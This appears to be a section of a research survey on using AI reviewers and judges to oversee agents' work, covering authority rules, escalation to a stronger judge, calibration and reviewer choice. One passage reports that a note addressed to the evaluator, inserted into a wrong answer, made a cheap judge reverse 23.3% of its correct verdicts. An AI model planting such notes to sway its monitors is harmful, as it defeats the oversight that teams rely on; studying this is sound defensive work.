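A reviewer that makes too many mistakes to have the final say can still be useful with less authority. *Who May Overrule the Agent?* (Ali, 2026) compared two rules for acting on the same reviews. One model proposed an option from a table of seven. The correct choice was the best overall option among those that met a fixed requirement. Under broad authority, the reviewer's recommendation always replaced the proposal. Under the evidence rule, the recommendation replaced the proposal only if the reviewer correctly showed that the proposal failed the requirement and the recommended option met it. A program checked this evidence against the table.

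In the first task, which was about choosing a policy, broad authority spoiled 85 of 96 correct proposals with each of the two models tested. The evidence rule spoiled none. A second task was about choosing public projects within a budget. The table gives the evidence rule's advantage over broad authority, in percentage points of best options chosen:

| Original proposal | Policy task, Qwen3-8B | Policy task, Mistral-Small-24B | Project task, Qwen3-8B | Project task, Mistral-Small-24B |
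|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already the best | +88.5 | +88.5 | +59.4 | +40.6 |
| Breaks the requirement | 0.0 | 0.0 | −2.1 | 0.0 |
| Allowed, but not the best | −2.1 | −6.3 | −51.0 | −87.5 |

The evidence rule can't spoil a correct proposal because no valid evidence against one exists. It also can't improve a proposal that breaks no requirement, and in the project task this blocked many useful changes. Which rule is better depends on how many proposals are already the best. In the project task, the evidence rule did better with Qwen only if more than 46% of the proposals that met the requirement were already the best. With Mistral, the threshold was 68%.

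Ali also tried giving the reviewer an explicit choice to keep the proposal, replace it or pass it on. Qwen then kept all 48 correct proposals, but it also kept 19 of 48 that broke the requirement. Mistral replaced every correct proposal with a worse one. Reviewers therefore still need limits on what they can change, even when told they may leave good work alone. The models were small and the tables artificial, so the rates are weak evidence about frontier reviewers. The approach also needs a requirement that a program can check, such as a spending limit or a failing test.

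Another way to limit a stronger reviewer's authority is to send it only the cases a cheap judge is unsure about. Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, tested this with Claude Opus 5.5 as the stronger reviewer and decision models as the cheap judges. Decision models return a probability for each possible verdict without writing any text. On LLMBar, which tests whether a judge can tell which of two answers follows the instructions, sending 17% of cases to Opus gave 91.7% accuracy, the same as using Opus for everything. On JudgeBench, which contains harder questions of correctness, sending 60% gave 92.3%, compared with 94.4% for Opus alone.

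Escalation can correct a mistake only when the first judge is unsure of its verdict. It also leaves that judge open to manipulation. When Subramanian inserted a note addressed to the evaluator into the wrong answer, Jev, one of the cheap judges in the escalation test, reversed 23.3% of its correct verdicts, while Opus reversed 0.4%. If such a note made the first judge confident, it would probably not escalate the case.

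On questions with a definite answer, a strong model may be more useful for writing reference answers than for judging. When GPT-5.6 wrote one reference answer per question, 11 of the 14 decision models scored between 90.3% and 93.4% on JudgeBench, close to Opus's score. In a related test with 16 answers to each question, writing one reference cost about a sixteenth as much as having GPT-5.6 reason about every answer. But a wrong reference would mislead the judge on all 16 answers, much as Opus's own wrong solution misled it in Gozel's experiment.

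### Check the reviewer's confidence

Escalation and confidence cutoffs depend on calibration, which a team can't infer from accuracy. Opus 5.5 was the most accurate of the four text-writing judges in Subramanian's main comparison but had the worst calibration. Its stated confidence differed from its accuracy by 8.7 percentage points on average, compared with 1.9 for Jev.

Forecasting provides a more extreme example. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) showed models only the rising case numbers from 50 simulated epidemics, in which cases grew exponentially until a health measure reversed the trend. The models had to forecast a range of future values with probabilities. More capable models made worse forecasts, with a rank correlation of −0.62 between capability and forecast quality across 27 models. When growth was linear before a similar drop, more capable models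 did better (+0.61).

The stronger models recognised the exponential growth and projected it further. This raised the top of their forecast range without lowering the bottom, so their forecasts were further off when the trend broke. The pattern also appeared in long-range forecasts of measles, house prices and hyperinflation. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 noted that a currency reform might stabilise Brazilian prices, but followed the trend anyway and gave a middle estimate about seven million times too high.

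The result depends heavily on the form of the question. In forecasts about a simulated strategy game, more capable models were worse at predicting the full range of outcomes (−0.42) but better at yes-or-no questions about the same games (+0.45). Telling the models that the data were about COVID-19 also reversed the pattern, but similar information didn't help with hyperinflation. Most reviewers give yes-or-no verdicts, so the result is not evidence that stronger judges are generally less calibrated. It is more relevant to a reviewer that estimates how much damage a bug could do or how well a research project will turn out.

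To check calibration, a team can group the labelled cases by the reviewer's stated confidence and compare average confidence with accuracy in each group. It should do this separately for acceptances and rejections, because a reviewer may be well calibrated on one but not the other. Even a well-calibrated reviewer's confidence may not help a team decide which cases to escalate. One that reports 80% confidence every time and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same whether it is right or wrong.

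### Matching the results to a choice

| What the labelled cases show | Choice |
|---|---|
| Review raises accuracy at the current base rate of error, even if the author obeys every false alarm, and does better than both a simpler check and the stronger model working alone | Trust the verdict, and retest when the reviewer or the author changes |
| Several reviewers find different errors, and together they beat the best one on new cases | Combine them |
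| A cheap reviewer is usually unsure when it is wrong, and a stronger one does better on those cases | Combine them by escalating uncertain cases |
| The reviewer finds real errors but raises too many false alarms to decide alone, and a person has time to check its criticisms | Restrict it to advice |
| A program can confirm some of the reviewer's objections | Let those objections decide, and treat the rest as advice |
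| There are too few labelled cases to estimate false alarms | Restrict it to advice while collecting more |
| Most of its objections are wrong or trivial, and checking them costs more than the errors it finds | Omit it |
| A simpler check does as well | Omit it and use the simpler check |
| The stronger model does better by itself at an acceptable cost | Omit the review and give the stronger model the task |
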